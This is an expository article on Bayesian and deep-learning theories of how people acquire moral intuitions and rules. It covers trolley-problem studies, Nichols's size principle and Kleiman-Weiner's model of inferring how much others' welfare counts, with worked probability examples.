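# Bayesian and deep-learning accounts of moral intuition

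## Moral intuition as a learning problem

A moral intuition is a moral verdict that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Someone who hears that a nurse has been watering down a patient's painkillers and selling the rest immediately judges that this is wrong. People have such intuitions even about cases they have never encountered, and a growing body of research in psychology and philosophy treats this ability as something they learn, much as they learn what words mean or how objects move.

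Two accounts of that learning compete. The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Sydney Levine and the philosopher Shaun Nichols treat it as probabilistic inference, in which the mind weighs possible rules, or possible motives behind an act, by how well each explains what people do and say. The philosopher Peter Railton, among others, thinks trained neural networks (computer programs that pick up patterns from many examples) are a better model of intuition. The two camps disagree about how much a learner needs to start with and how much people should trust the resulting intuitions.

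### The trolley cases

Much of the evidence comes from a family of invented dilemmas. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person to save five. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, presented versions of both cases to visitors to a website. Of those who saw the switch case first, 89 percent thought the act was permissible, compared with 11 percent of those who saw the footbridge case first.

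Several differences could explain the gap. Pushing involves bodily contact, and it brings a new threat to the victim, where the switch only diverts an existing one. It also uses the man's death as a means, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. This last difference matters under the principle of double effect, which holds that a harm that would be wrong as the means to a good end may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of pursuing it. To isolate this difference, Hauser and colleagues wrote a second pair of cases in which both agents throw a switch. Ned can send the train onto a loop where a man's body will slow it down, which gives the five time to escape. Oscar can send it onto a similar loop where a heavy object will slow it down, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Fifty-six percent of people permitted Ned's act and 72 percent permitted Oscar's.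 So people respond to the distinction between means and side effect on its own, but this 16-point gap is much smaller than the original 78-point gap, and contact or the new threat probably explains much of the footbridge result.

The pattern is widespread. Hauser and colleagues found the split between switch and footbridge in every subgroup large enough to test, by age, sex, religion, schooling and nationality, though more than four fifths of their sample for that comparison came from the United States. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) later reported answers from 70,000 people. In every country, more people endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case (81 percent on average) than in a loop case like Ned's (72 percent), and more in the loop case than on the footbridge (51 percent), though the percentages varied considerably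 between countries. The 51 percent for the footbridge is much higher than the earlier figure of 11 percent. This may be partly because Awad and colleagues asked what the man should do, while Hauser and colleagues asked what was permissible. The sample may also have contributed, since it consisted of volunteers on a viral website, about a third of them young, college-educated men.

People are much worse at explaining these verdicts than at reaching them. Hauser and colleagues asked participants who had permitted the switch and condemned the push to justify the difference. The standard was very lenient, since an answer passed if it named any factual difference between the cases and based the verdict on it, but 70 percent of the 330 usable answers failed. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others defended turning the train by counting lives and condemned the push because killing is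 wrong, without reconciling the two reasons. People who had read moral philosophy did somewhat better (41 percent passed, against 27 percent of the rest). For Ned and Oscar, there were only 23 usable answers, and three passed.

However, this failure is selective. In *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) compared three principles: that harm is worse when caused by action than by omission, when used as a means than when it is a side effect, and when it involves physical contact than when it doesn't. Participants judged 32 scenarios each and generally cited action and contact to explain their judgments, but not the distinction between means and side effect. People can evidently identify some of their moral principles consciously, at least after the fact. This selectivity is a problem for an older tradition in psychology, whose leading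 figure, Lawrence Kohlberg, measured moral development by the justifications people could give. Cushman and Greene (2011) point out that ordinary verdicts often match principles that philosophers and lawyers have spelled out, and that in at least some cases people don't know they are following those principles.

### What children hear and what they come to know

A child who learns to distinguish means from side effects is unlikely to have been taught the distinction explicitly, since most adults could not explain it. She learns from scoldings, stories and examples, each of which fits many rules. "Don't hit your sister" is consistent with a rule against hitting sisters, hitting anybody, causing pain, or causing pain on purpose. Yet children end up with roughly the same rules as the people around them and apply them to situations nobody has discussed with them. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky,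 call this kind of gap between evidence and knowledge the poverty of the stimulus. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) makes the moral version one of two fundamental arguments for his theory.

Kleiman-Weiner, in *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, adds that the evidence is poor in kind as well as in amount. People see movements and hear sounds, but none of these is labeled "wrong", so something in the mind has to supply what is missing. It must also let children in different places develop different moralities. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) give the example of favoring one's relatives, which some societies condemn as nepotism and others regard as a duty.

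Mikhail argues that the principles are innate. He describes people as intuitive lawyers, born with a moral faculty comparable to the language faculty. In his account, their judgments about trolley problems follow from tacit knowledge of two legal rules: a ban on intentional battery and the principle of double effect.

A different answer appeals to emotion. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt showed that people confronted with disgusting but harmless acts often condemn them confidently and then run out of reasons, and he concluded that feeling had produced the verdict. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, traces many intuitions to emotional responses inherited from our primate ancestors, which can conflict with slower, abstract reasoning. But the inability to give reasons is weak evidence for emotion in particular. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010)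 separate the claim that moral judgment is rapid, automatic and unconscious from the claim that emotion drives it, and someone could accept the first without the second. Ned and Oscar both throw a switch at a distance, so a flinch at pushing someone cannot explain why people judge them differently. Some process has to work out who is causing what, and with what aim, before an emotion can respond.

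Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, defends the third answer, that people learn morality by the same general processes they use to learn about the physical and social world. He replies to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument that innate rules would not remove the problem. An infant born with a rule against battery could not apply it until she could tell a shove from a stumble and a harm from a benefit, and she has to learn those distinctions from equally limited experience, with little instruction. Railton suggests that if general learning processes are enough for this, they may be enough for learning the rules too.

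The "perhaps" is needed because a child sees people shove and stumble every day, and her guesses about them are soon corrected, whereas few children get any feedback on side effects that kill. Agreement across 42 countries doesn't settle the question either. Innate principles would explain a shared order of verdicts, but people everywhere also grow up among agents who have bodies and intentions and who dislike being used, and they might learn similar lessons from that. Railton grants that no learner starts from nothing, so the dispute is about what is innate and how much. An older middle position comes from constructivist psychologists since Jean Piaget, who, as Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) describe them in *Moral Development*, have held that children's moral views are neither programmed at birth nor copied from their parents.

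### Competence and performance

Any account of moral learning needs a standard for what counts as having learned. Moral performance is the production of appropriate verdicts, whatever produces them. Moral competence is the ability to reach appropriate verdicts because of the considerations that bear on them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, illustrate the gap with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes as well, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and it would not thereby be any good at mathematics. (Linguists use the same pair of words differently: for Chomsky competence is a speaker's tacit knowledge of a language and performance is the actual use of it. Mikhail borrows the words in that sense.)

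Competence in this sense requires that verdicts depend on the morally relevant features. It does not require an ability to state the principle, which most people in the trolley studies lacked. Experimenters can test for competence by changing one thing at a time. When they reword a case without changing its moral content, the verdict should stay the same. Kilov and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which language models, programs trained to predict text, failed this test because simple rewording reversed their verdicts. When experimenters change a relevant feature and keep the wording nearly constant, as with Ned and Oscar, the verdict should be free to change. People's results on this second test are mixed. Different groups judged the two men differently, but only 5.8 percent of those who read both stories in one session did so. Hauser and colleagues presume that people gave identical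 answers because the stories were so similar and came one after the other.

### Bayes' rule, Marr's levels and neural networks

The probabilistic account starts from a rule for changing one's mind. Suppose Ana is waiting in a restaurant for a friend who is twenty minutes late. Either the friend has forgotten or she is on her way. Ana knows that her friend forgets one dinner in ten, so before looking at the clock she gives "forgot" a probability of 0.1 and "on her way" a probability of 0.9. These are the priors. Next come the likelihoods, the probability of the evidence if each hypothesis is true. A friend who has forgotten is certain to be missing after twenty minutes, which gives a likelihood of 1. When she remembers, she is this late one time in ten, which gives 0.1. Bayes' rule combines the two:

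P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / [sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. For "forgot", the posterior is (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If the friend still hasn't arrived after forty minutes, a delay that happens only one time in a hundred when she remembers, the same calculation gives 0.1 / 0.109, or about 0.92.

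In moral learning the hypotheses are candidate rules, and the data are the acts that people permit, condemn or punish. Bayes' rule shows how a person can learn a lot from little evidence, because the prior already makes some hypotheses more probable than others, and because one observation can count heavily if the rival hypotheses make it improbable. But a Bayesian learner can choose only among the hypotheses in its hypothesis space. If Ana is waiting for a friend who is in another branch of the same restaurant, and she never considers this possibility, she won't infer it however long she waits. Anyone who explains moral learning this way therefore also has to explain where the hypothesis space comes from.

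David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why a given output is the right one. The algorithmic level concerns the steps the system follows, and the implementation level concerns the physical material that carries them out. A shopkeeper who adds a bill in her head and a till that adds it electronically solve the same problem by different steps in different materials. Bayesian models of moral judgment belong mainly to the computational level, where Mikhail thinks an adequate theory of moral cognition will often have to start. Such a model can be right about the problem and leave open how the brain solves it, and nobody supposes that a four-year-old does the model's calculations. But a theorist can then excuse a poor fit by attributing it to the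 algorithm or the implementation, so the model gains support only where it predicts verdicts that its rivals do not.

An artificial neural network is, by contrast, a working mechanism. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The first layer receives pixels or words, and the last produces an answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors over many examples. No programmer writes the rule that connects input to answer, and it can be hard to find one afterwards. Railton thinks people are similar in that their implicit models of the world contain "hidden layers" of relations that guide choice and that introspection cannot reach. That would explain why people cannot justify their verdicts on Ned and Oscar, but an innate grammar operating below awareness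 would explain it equally well.

Bayesian and deep-learning accounts are not rivals at every level, since a network might carry out, or approximate, the inference that a Bayesian model describes. Railton counts Bayesian updating and reinforcement learning (learning from reward) as the modern successors of David Hume's theory of how experience shapes belief.

### How the subject formed

John Rawls suggested in 1971 that a sense of justice might resemble a speaker's sense of grammar, and Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke took up the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998). The tools for a learning account came from elsewhere in cognitive science, where in the 2000s Tenenbaum and others built Bayesian models of how children grasp a new word or concept from a handful of examples. Learning from so few examples is a small-scale version of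 the poverty of the stimulus. In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner, Levine and Tenenbaum, with Tobias Gerstenberg, applied the approach to trolley problems with a model of how people infer intentions.

The field still barely had a name when Railton's article appeared in a 2017 special issue of the journal *Cognition*. Railton had searched for the phrase "moral learning" in Google Books' phrase-frequency tool from 1950 onward and found no results, although "moral development" and "social learning" had both peaked around 1980. In their introduction to the issue, *Moral learning*, Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017) observe that fifteen years of work on the mechanisms of moral judgment had overshadowed the question of how people learn them. Greene (2017) replied to Railton in the same journal that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions.

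The following year the Bayesian group received a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a larger project, *Reverse-Engineering the Moral Mind*, which supported Tenenbaum, Kleiman-Weiner and Levine from July 2018 to July 2021. They used "reverse-engineer" to mean explaining a capacity precisely enough that an engineer could rebuild it. They hypothesized that consequentialism, deontology and contractualism, philosophical traditions usually treated as competitors, each describe a part of ordinary moral thinking. Consequentialism focuses on outcomes, deontology on duties and rules, and contractualism on what people could agree on. They proposed to combine the three in a single computational model and test its predictions in large online experiments.

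## Learning moral rules from a few examples

Shaun Nichols uses Bayesian learning to explain how people acquire moral rules. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues offered this as an alternative to explanations based on emotion or innate grammar. They argued that the size principle, a form of statistical reasoning that also helps children learn words, can lead a child from scant and ambiguous evidence to rules narrower than a utilitarian's. A utilitarian judges acts only by how much good or harm results, and so has no basic reason to treat causing a harm differently from letting it happen. Most people do treat them differently. For example, they understand the rule against breaking promises as requiring them to keep their own promises, but not to make sure that their neighbors keep theirs. A rule that forbids causing an outcome but not letting it happen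 is act-based, while one that forbids both is outcome-based.

*Rational Rules* (Nichols, 2021) extended the approach to people's expectations about new rules, to acts that no rule mentions, and to the difference between universal and local rules. Nichols thinks that children learn many rules because adults tell them, rather than through punishment, as a rat learns to avoid the electrified corner of a cage. In a review of the book, May (2023) agrees that rewards and punishments alone cannot explain moral rules, but thinks they help children learn the exceptions, which parents rarely spell out. A child may learn that white lies are acceptable because nobody punishes them and because hearing one doesn't hurt her much.

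### The size principle

May explains the principle with dice. A friend owns dice with six to ten sides. Out of sight, she picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided one is the best guess, because a bigger die would probably have shown a higher number. Each face comes up one time in six on the smallest die and one time in ten on the largest, so this exact series of rolls is (10/6)^12, or about 460, times as probable with the smallest die as with the largest.

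The same reasoning works for a rule if one thinks of it as a set of cases. For a rule h that covers |h| kinds of case, the likelihood of n examples is

P(d | h) = (1/|h|)^n

as long as the rule covers all the examples. If it fails to cover even one, the likelihood is zero. The formula assumes that the examples come at random from the cases that the rule covers. In word learning, a child who hears people call three Dalmatians by a new word will tend to take it to mean Dalmatians and not dogs in general, because three random dogs would rarely all be Dalmatians.

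Suppose Mia, who is new to a nursery, has to work out its rule about paint on the floor. A child can spill paint, flick it, drip it or tread it in, or let somebody else do any of these when she could have stopped them. An act-based rule covers the first four cases, and an outcome-based rule covers all eight. Mia hears the teacher object three times, each time to a child who put the paint there himself. The likelihood of these examples is (1/4)^3 = 1/64 under the act-based rule and (1/8)^3 = 1/512 under the outcome-based rule, so they favor the act-based rule by 8 to 1.

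Mia may have started out leaning the other way. If she thought that the nursery simply wanted a clean floor, she might have given the outcome-based rule prior odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by the evidence leaves odds of 2 to 1 for the act-based rule, or a probability of two thirds. After one example she would still have favored the outcome-based rule by 2 to 1, and after two she would have been undecided. After ten, the odds would be 256 to 1 for the act-based rule. But if the teacher then scolds a child for standing by while a friend flicks paint, the likelihood of the act-based rule falls to zero, and Mia has to give it up. (A more realistic learner would allow for the possibility that the teacher was just in a bad mood.)

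Nobody has to tell Mia that standing by is allowed, and this is the theory's answer to the poverty of the stimulus.

Nichols explains the distinction between means and side effects in the same way. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms. If a child hears adults condemn only intended harms, the size principle favors a rule against those alone, so she learns the distinction between Ned and Oscar without anyone stating it. It is less clear that children's evidence follows this pattern. Parents scold a child for waking the baby with a drum even when they know he wasn't drumming to wake it.

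### What people infer from a few violations

In the 2016 experiments, participants saw examples of people violating a new rule and then judged which other cases broke it. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), the examples had the form "X did an action A that caused outcome C". Participants extended the rule to other actions with similar outcomes, but not to failures to prevent such outcomes unless the examples had included omissions. A single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule.

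These results fit the size principle, but they would also fit any other preference for narrow rules, including an innate one. A better test would keep the examples the same and change the size of the set they come from. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) ran such a test in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, but they studied a different kind of narrowness, in whom a rule applies to. They told 480 adults about an island of roughly 100 people, usually divided into two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labeled each as breaking a rule. Participants decided whether the rule also applied to ribbon-wearers from the other group and to a visitor.

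The researchers varied the sampled group's share of the population. If a rule against ribbons binds everybody, it would be a strange coincidence for all four offenders to belong to a group that makes up a fifth of the island, but not to one that makes up four fifths. As predicted, participants confined the rule to the sampled group less often when that group was larger. They did so in 54 percent of usable trials when the group made up 20 percent of the population, 45 percent when it made up half, and 43 percent when it made up 80 percent. When the island had only one group, the figure fell to 19 percent, though that condition also removed the contrast between two groups. An automatic tendency to tie rules to groups cannot explain why the answers depended on the group's size.

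However, the effect is much smaller than the formula implies. Four violations from a 20 percent minority favor the narrow rule by 5^4, or 625 to 1. The ratio is 16 to 1 for a group that makes up half the island and about 2.4 to 1 for an 80 percent majority. A learner who began with even odds would therefore believe the narrow rule with probabilities of over 99, 94 and 71 percent, respectively. Partington and colleagues also found that people chose inclusive rules more often than an unbiased Bayesian model would, and they suggest that people may be biased toward such rules. But if the share of people choosing the narrow rule reflects its probability, no single prior fits all three conditions. A prior strong enough to reduce 625 to 1 to roughly even odds would leave almost nobody choosing the narrow rule in the 80 percent condition, where it made up 43 percent of answers. People seem to give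 four examples much less weight than four independent draws deserve, or some people are not reasoning this way at all.

Partington and colleagues also ran the 20 and 80 percent conditions with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds used the size of the group, but five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone in both conditions. This is a problem for a theory of how children acquire rules, because by the age of three they already have a subtle understanding of rules in other respects. The younger children probably had the statistical ability. In an earlier experiment by Kushnir and others, three- and four-year-olds who watched someone take blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles inferred that the person preferred the flowers. Children may not apply this ability to the question of whom a rule binds until they are older.

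### How adults choose their examples

The size principle gives Mia a reason to prefer the narrow rule only if her examples come from the cases the correct rule covers. Suppose instead that the teacher reacts to whatever the children do. The chance that a boy spills paint is then the same under both rules, and so is the chance that the teacher objects. The three examples therefore favor neither rule, and Mia keeps her original odds of 4 to 1 for the outcome-based rule.

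Real children may be in this position. May reports that Nichols relies on ordinary experience and recorded conversations with children, which suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. Partington and colleagues cite Wright and Bartsch's analysis of parents' talk, which found that young children rarely receive explicit moral instruction, and that it usually consists of injunctions like "no!" or "don't!". So children do hear the kind of examples that should lead to act-based rules, but they might hear the same examples whatever rule their parents had in mind. Small children often do things they shouldn't and have few chances to prevent what others do, so a parent who believed in an outcome-based rule against hitting would still mostly say "don't hit".

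Nichols can reply with pedagogical sampling, an idea he uses elsewhere in the theory. The learner assumes that the teacher knows the rules and chooses what to say so that the learner will grasp them. A mother who wanted her son to stop other children from hitting would teach him badly if she mentioned only his own hitting. If that is all she ever mentions, he has some evidence that the rule covers only what he does himself. The reply is convincing when adults set out to teach a rule, but less so when an adult is only shouting across a playground to stop a child.

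Mia doesn't need to be certain that the teacher chooses her examples, though. Suppose she thinks that half of them come at random from the cases the rule covers and half from what the children happen to do, with the four ways of putting paint on the floor equally common. The probability of each example is then 1/4 under the act-based rule and 3/16 under the outcome-based one, so each example favors the act-based rule by 4 to 3 instead of 2 to 1. She would need eight examples to reach the odds she previously reached with three. Similar uncertainty might also explain part of the weak response on the island, where participants couldn't know how the video's makers had picked the four offenders.

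The size principle can therefore still apply when there is considerable doubt about how examples were sampled, provided that children hear enough of them. Finding out whether they do requires studying their everyday lives. Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, argues that models and laboratory experiments can show how people could learn morality, but that researchers must also observe children outside the laboratory to show how they do learn it. She adds that adults pass on norms unintentionally through their emotional reactions. A father's look of disgust at a man who walks past an injured stranger gives his child an example of a wrongful omission, but a transcript of their conversation would not record it.

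May also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols's theory can accommodate rules against these, because a learner who hears about omissions should infer a wider rule. The theory then predicts that children hear adults complain about omissions more often in the areas where the rules are wide, and researchers could check this against recordings.

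### Expecting the next rule to resemble the last

One example of paint on the floor favors the act-based rule by only 2 to 1. Yet one example was enough for the participants in the 2016 experiment, so they probably already expected rules to be act-based. Ayars and Nichols (2017) propose in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that people learn this expectation from the rules they already know, most of which are act-based. An innate bias would also explain it.

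Someone who opens three bags of marbles and finds that each contains a single color will expect the same of the fourth, and will guess from one blue marble that the whole bag is blue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of general expectation an overhypothesis. A hierarchical Bayesian model learns about each bag and about bags in general at the same time, and it uses what it learns about the general pattern as the prior for the next bag.

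A simple version shows how this could work for rules. Suppose a learner starts with no idea what proportion of rules are act-based and considers every proportion equally likely. After she has learned m rules, of which k are act-based, the probability that the next one is act-based is

(k + 1) / (m + 2)

The probability of an act-based rule is 4/5 after three act-based rules and 1/5 after three outcome-based rules. The second figure gives odds of 4 to 1 for an outcome-based rule, the same odds Mia started with. She would have had good reason to start with those odds if she had come from another nursery with three outcome-based rules.

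Ayars and Nichols tested whether people form such expectations. In one study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three outcome-based rules, and then received evidence about a new rule. Those who learned outcome-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade letting the outcome happen. In another study, three outcome-based rules had a stronger effect than one, as the formula predicts (one rule gives odds of 2 to 1, and three give 4 to 1). In a further study, participants who saw strict liability laws, which punish people even for accidents, were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

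The experiments show that people's expectations about new rules respond to evidence, which removes one reason for thinking that the bias must be innate. They don't show that experience created the bias, because an innate expectation could also change with evidence. The simplest version of the theory also has trouble explaining how quickly expectations change. An adult may have learned hundreds of act-based rules, and even if she had learned a thousand, three exceptions would lower the probability that the next rule is act-based only to about 99.6 percent. Participants must therefore be treating the rules in the experiment as a separate system with its own pattern. A hierarchical model can represent this by adding a level at which people learn how much systems of rules differ from one another, which is sensible to learn for anyone who moves between home, school and games.

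### Acts that no rule mentions

No matter how many rules a child learns, they won't mention most of the things she could do. People often fill this gap with a closure principle. Under the principle of natural liberty, any act that no rule forbids is allowed, while under the opposite principle, residual prohibition, any act that no rule permits is forbidden. In Mikhail's theory, closure is part of the innate moral grammar. Nichols argues in *Closure*, a chapter of his book, that people can learn the principle from the way adults teach.

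He again explains this by pedagogical sampling. If a helpful teacher lists what is forbidden, a learner can expect the list to contain the things she most needs to avoid. If the teacher would mention a forbidden act nine times in ten, the teacher is ten times as likely to leave out an act that is allowed as one that is forbidden. A learner who started with even odds should then think there is about a 91 percent chance that an omitted act is allowed. If the teacher lists permissions instead, the same reasoning suggests that an omitted act is probably forbidden.

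Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, tested this in a series of experiments. People who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, and people who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition. In the first two studies, however, with 114 and 49 participants, only the prohibition groups' answers differed reliably from chance. People who learned a mixture of both leaned somewhat toward liberty. Some participants gave explanations that fit the theory. One wrote that if a barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". People are less ready to assume liberty when the unmentioned act might do harm.

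The barn comes from a story about mice, which Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) reused in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, a study whose co-authors include Nichols and his nativist critic. In the story, a farm has four barns, and the mice's rule book contains only two rules. Forty adults read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and another forty read that mice must not visit them. Everyone then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, from 1 to 6. The average was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions. This difference is very large, but participants had been told that the book had only two rules, which came close to assuring them that the list was complete, and parents don't give children that assurance.

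Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 thought that the green barn was okay, and the older ones were more likely to think so. After two permissions, 23 of 34 thought that it was not okay, which fell just short of statistical significance. When the rules said that mice have to visit the red and yellow barns, adults were split over whether Marky may visit the green barn, with an average of 4.02, though they leaned against calling it forbidden. Among the children, 23 of 33 thought it was not okay. On a Bayesian account, children and adults who draw different conclusions from the same two rules must differ in what they already believed or assumed. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may enforce norms strictly or confuse what one ought to do with what one can do, and that American adults may infer liberty partly because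 their culture values individual choice.

### Universal and relative claims

People treat some moral claims as true everywhere and others as true only for a particular group. They usually regard "stealing is wrong" as universal, and many regard "don't marry your cousin" as more like a local custom. Nichols thinks people use agreement as evidence of which kind a claim is. May illustrates this with a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month. At first she may assume this holds everywhere, but then she sees films in which people talk about July as summer. It is more plausible that both sides are right, each about its own hemisphere, than that the people in the films are mistaken.

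A Bayesian learner can use the level of agreement about a moral claim to infer whether it is universally true or relative to a group, because agreement is more probable if the claim is universal. Suppose Mia asks ten people whether an act is wrong. If it is universally wrong, and each person has a 90% chance of recognizing this, the probability that all ten call it wrong is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If the answer depends on each person's own group, and each group is equally likely to consider the act wrong or not, the probability is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. Unanimous agreement therefore favors the universal claim by roughly 360 to 1. If only five of the ten call the act wrong, the same assumptions favor the relative claim by about 165 to 1.

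In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report several experiments in which participants were more likely to treat a claim as universally true when told that the vast majority of people agreed with it than when told that a bare majority did.

The calculation assumes that the ten people formed their opinions independently. If they all simply repeat what the same preacher taught them, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one opinion, and the odds for the universal claim fall from 360 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019), in *Simulating Metaethics*, object that Nichols's defense of this reasoning depends on substantive assumptions, and they examine the independence of moral beliefs in particular. The objection is serious for morality because people learn much of it from their parents and neighbors, as Nichols's own theory of rules implies. His psychological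 claim can still be true, since people may rely on consensus even when it is poor evidence.

### Rules and their purposes

The data in each of these inferences are mostly other people's moral judgments. A child who reasoned perfectly from them would learn her community's rules, including any that protect only its members. Nativists add that she could not formulate the candidate rules without concepts such as intention and cause, which the theory assumes.

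*Learning social rules* raises a different difficulty. The post accepts that it makes sense to learn arbitrary rules and laws this way, but argues that moral rules should not be arbitrary. People can ask what a rule is for and then see where it fails to serve that purpose, much as legislators find and close a loophole. If a rule against harming people is meant to prevent suffering, it is hard to see why the rule should not cover suffering that someone could easily have prevented. Nichols's answer is that act-based rules serve common human goals well because they are easy to follow and enforce, so a person who looked for their purpose might decide to keep them.

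But people sometimes revise their rules, and the size principle doesn't explain every revision. Nichols suggests that different evidence could lead people to more inclusive moralities. May replies with the example of American attitudes toward gay people. Polls found that these changed across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so the main cause can't be that younger people learned different rules than their parents did. May thinks a larger factor was that many people discovered that a child, friend or colleague they loved and respected was gay. They could not go on accepting that person's relationship while condemning others like it, and many resolved the inconsistency by accepting them all.

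## Learning how much other people count

In May's example, people changed their moral views because they cared about a particular child or friend. Nichols's theory covers which acts are forbidden, but it has no measure of how much one person's good matters to another. Many moral questions depend on that, such as whether a man may hire his brother ahead of a better-qualified stranger, or how much comfort a woman should give up for people she will never meet. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how children could learn the answers that people around them give, and how those answers could change over generations.

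In the model, people choose between acts by weighing their own good against other people's. A child watches these choices and infers the values behind them. She then forms her own values, partly by adopting those of people she cares about and partly by making her principles fit her feelings.

### Utility that includes other people

Utility is a number for how much somebody values an outcome. If R_i is the welfare that person i gets from the outcome, a purely selfish person's utility is simply R_i. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add the welfare of others:

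U_i = (1 − γ) × R_i + γ × [sum of α_ij × R_j over every other person j]

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how much i cares about other people relative to herself. The welfare weight α_ij is how much the welfare of a particular person j counts in her decisions about others. When γ is 0, i is selfish. When γ is 0.5 and α_ij is 1, j's welfare counts as much as her own. Welfare can include achievement, knowledge or liberty as well as pleasure, as long as a single number can represent them together.

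A child could hardly learn a separate welfare weight for everyone, and a list of such weights would be no help when a newcomer arrived. The model therefore derives them from six principles, each of which gives weight to a kind of relationship: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (with particular people who cooperate with the agent, such as friends and neighbors) and indirect reciprocity (among members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends). The formula is

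α_ij = φ_ij + [sum of w_p × f_p(i, j) over the principles p]

The function f_p is 1 if the relationship holds between i and j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_p is the weight i puts on the principle. The six weights sum to 1, and γ is whatever remains after the weight on self. The term φ_ij stands for any feelings about j that the principles don't explain.

Suppose Leila gives a weight of 0.40 to herself, 0.25 to kin, 0.15 to her in-group, 0.10 to direct reciprocity, and 0.05 each to indirect reciprocity and all people. A cousin from her own group then has a welfare weight of 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45. A neighbor from another group with whom she trades favors has a weight of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and a stranger from that group has 0.05. Leila can use the same weights to work out how much a cousin she has never met counts.

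People don't always do what they value most, so the model makes choice noisy. The probability of an act a is

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / [sum of exp(β × U(a′)) over every available act a′]

where U(a) is the utility that the agent expects from the act. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she takes the best option more and more reliably.

### Inferring values from conduct

A simplified example shows how a child could work backwards from an act to the values behind it. Nadia, who is six, sees Tom come across a stranger in difficulty. Helping would cost Tom 2 units of welfare and give the stranger 10. Nadia assumes that Tom puts 0.7 on himself and 0.3 on others, and that β is 1. She considers only two hypotheses: that Tom is parochial, with a welfare weight of 0.1 for a stranger, or that he is impartial, with a weight of 0.8. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. Helping has a utility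 of

0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = −1.1 if Tom is parochial

0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.0 if he is impartial

The choice rule turns these into probabilities of helping of 0.25 and 0.73. If Nadia starts with even odds and Tom helps, the probability that he is impartial rises to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.25), or about 75 percent. A second act of help raises it to 90 percent. If he had walked past the first time, it would have fallen to 26 percent. (The example takes one liberty. Because the six weights sum to 1 in the full model, a man who puts 0.7 on himself can't give anyone else a welfare weight above 0.3, unless he has special feelings for them.)

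Some acts of kindness would teach Nadia much less. If the same small effort brought the stranger 100 units instead of 10, even a parochial Tom would help 83 percent of the time, and seeing him do it would raise the probability that he is impartial to only 55 percent. An act is informative when people with different values would probably choose differently. Unlike a child who merely copied Tom's behavior, Nadia would also learn something about how he would make other kinds of decisions, such as how to divide a reward between his brother and a stranger.

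The model is hierarchical, so Nadia learns about groups as well as individuals. She assumes that each person's weights vary around a norm for that person's group, and she infers the norm and the individual weights together. Suppose she thinks Tom's village is equally likely to be mostly impartial (80 percent of its people impartial and the rest parochial) or mostly parochial (the proportions reversed). She then sees four different villagers each help a stranger once, which raises the probability that the village is mostly impartial to 92 percent. She should now be about 75 percent confident that a fifth villager she has never observed is impartial, which is as confident as she was about Tom after watching him help.

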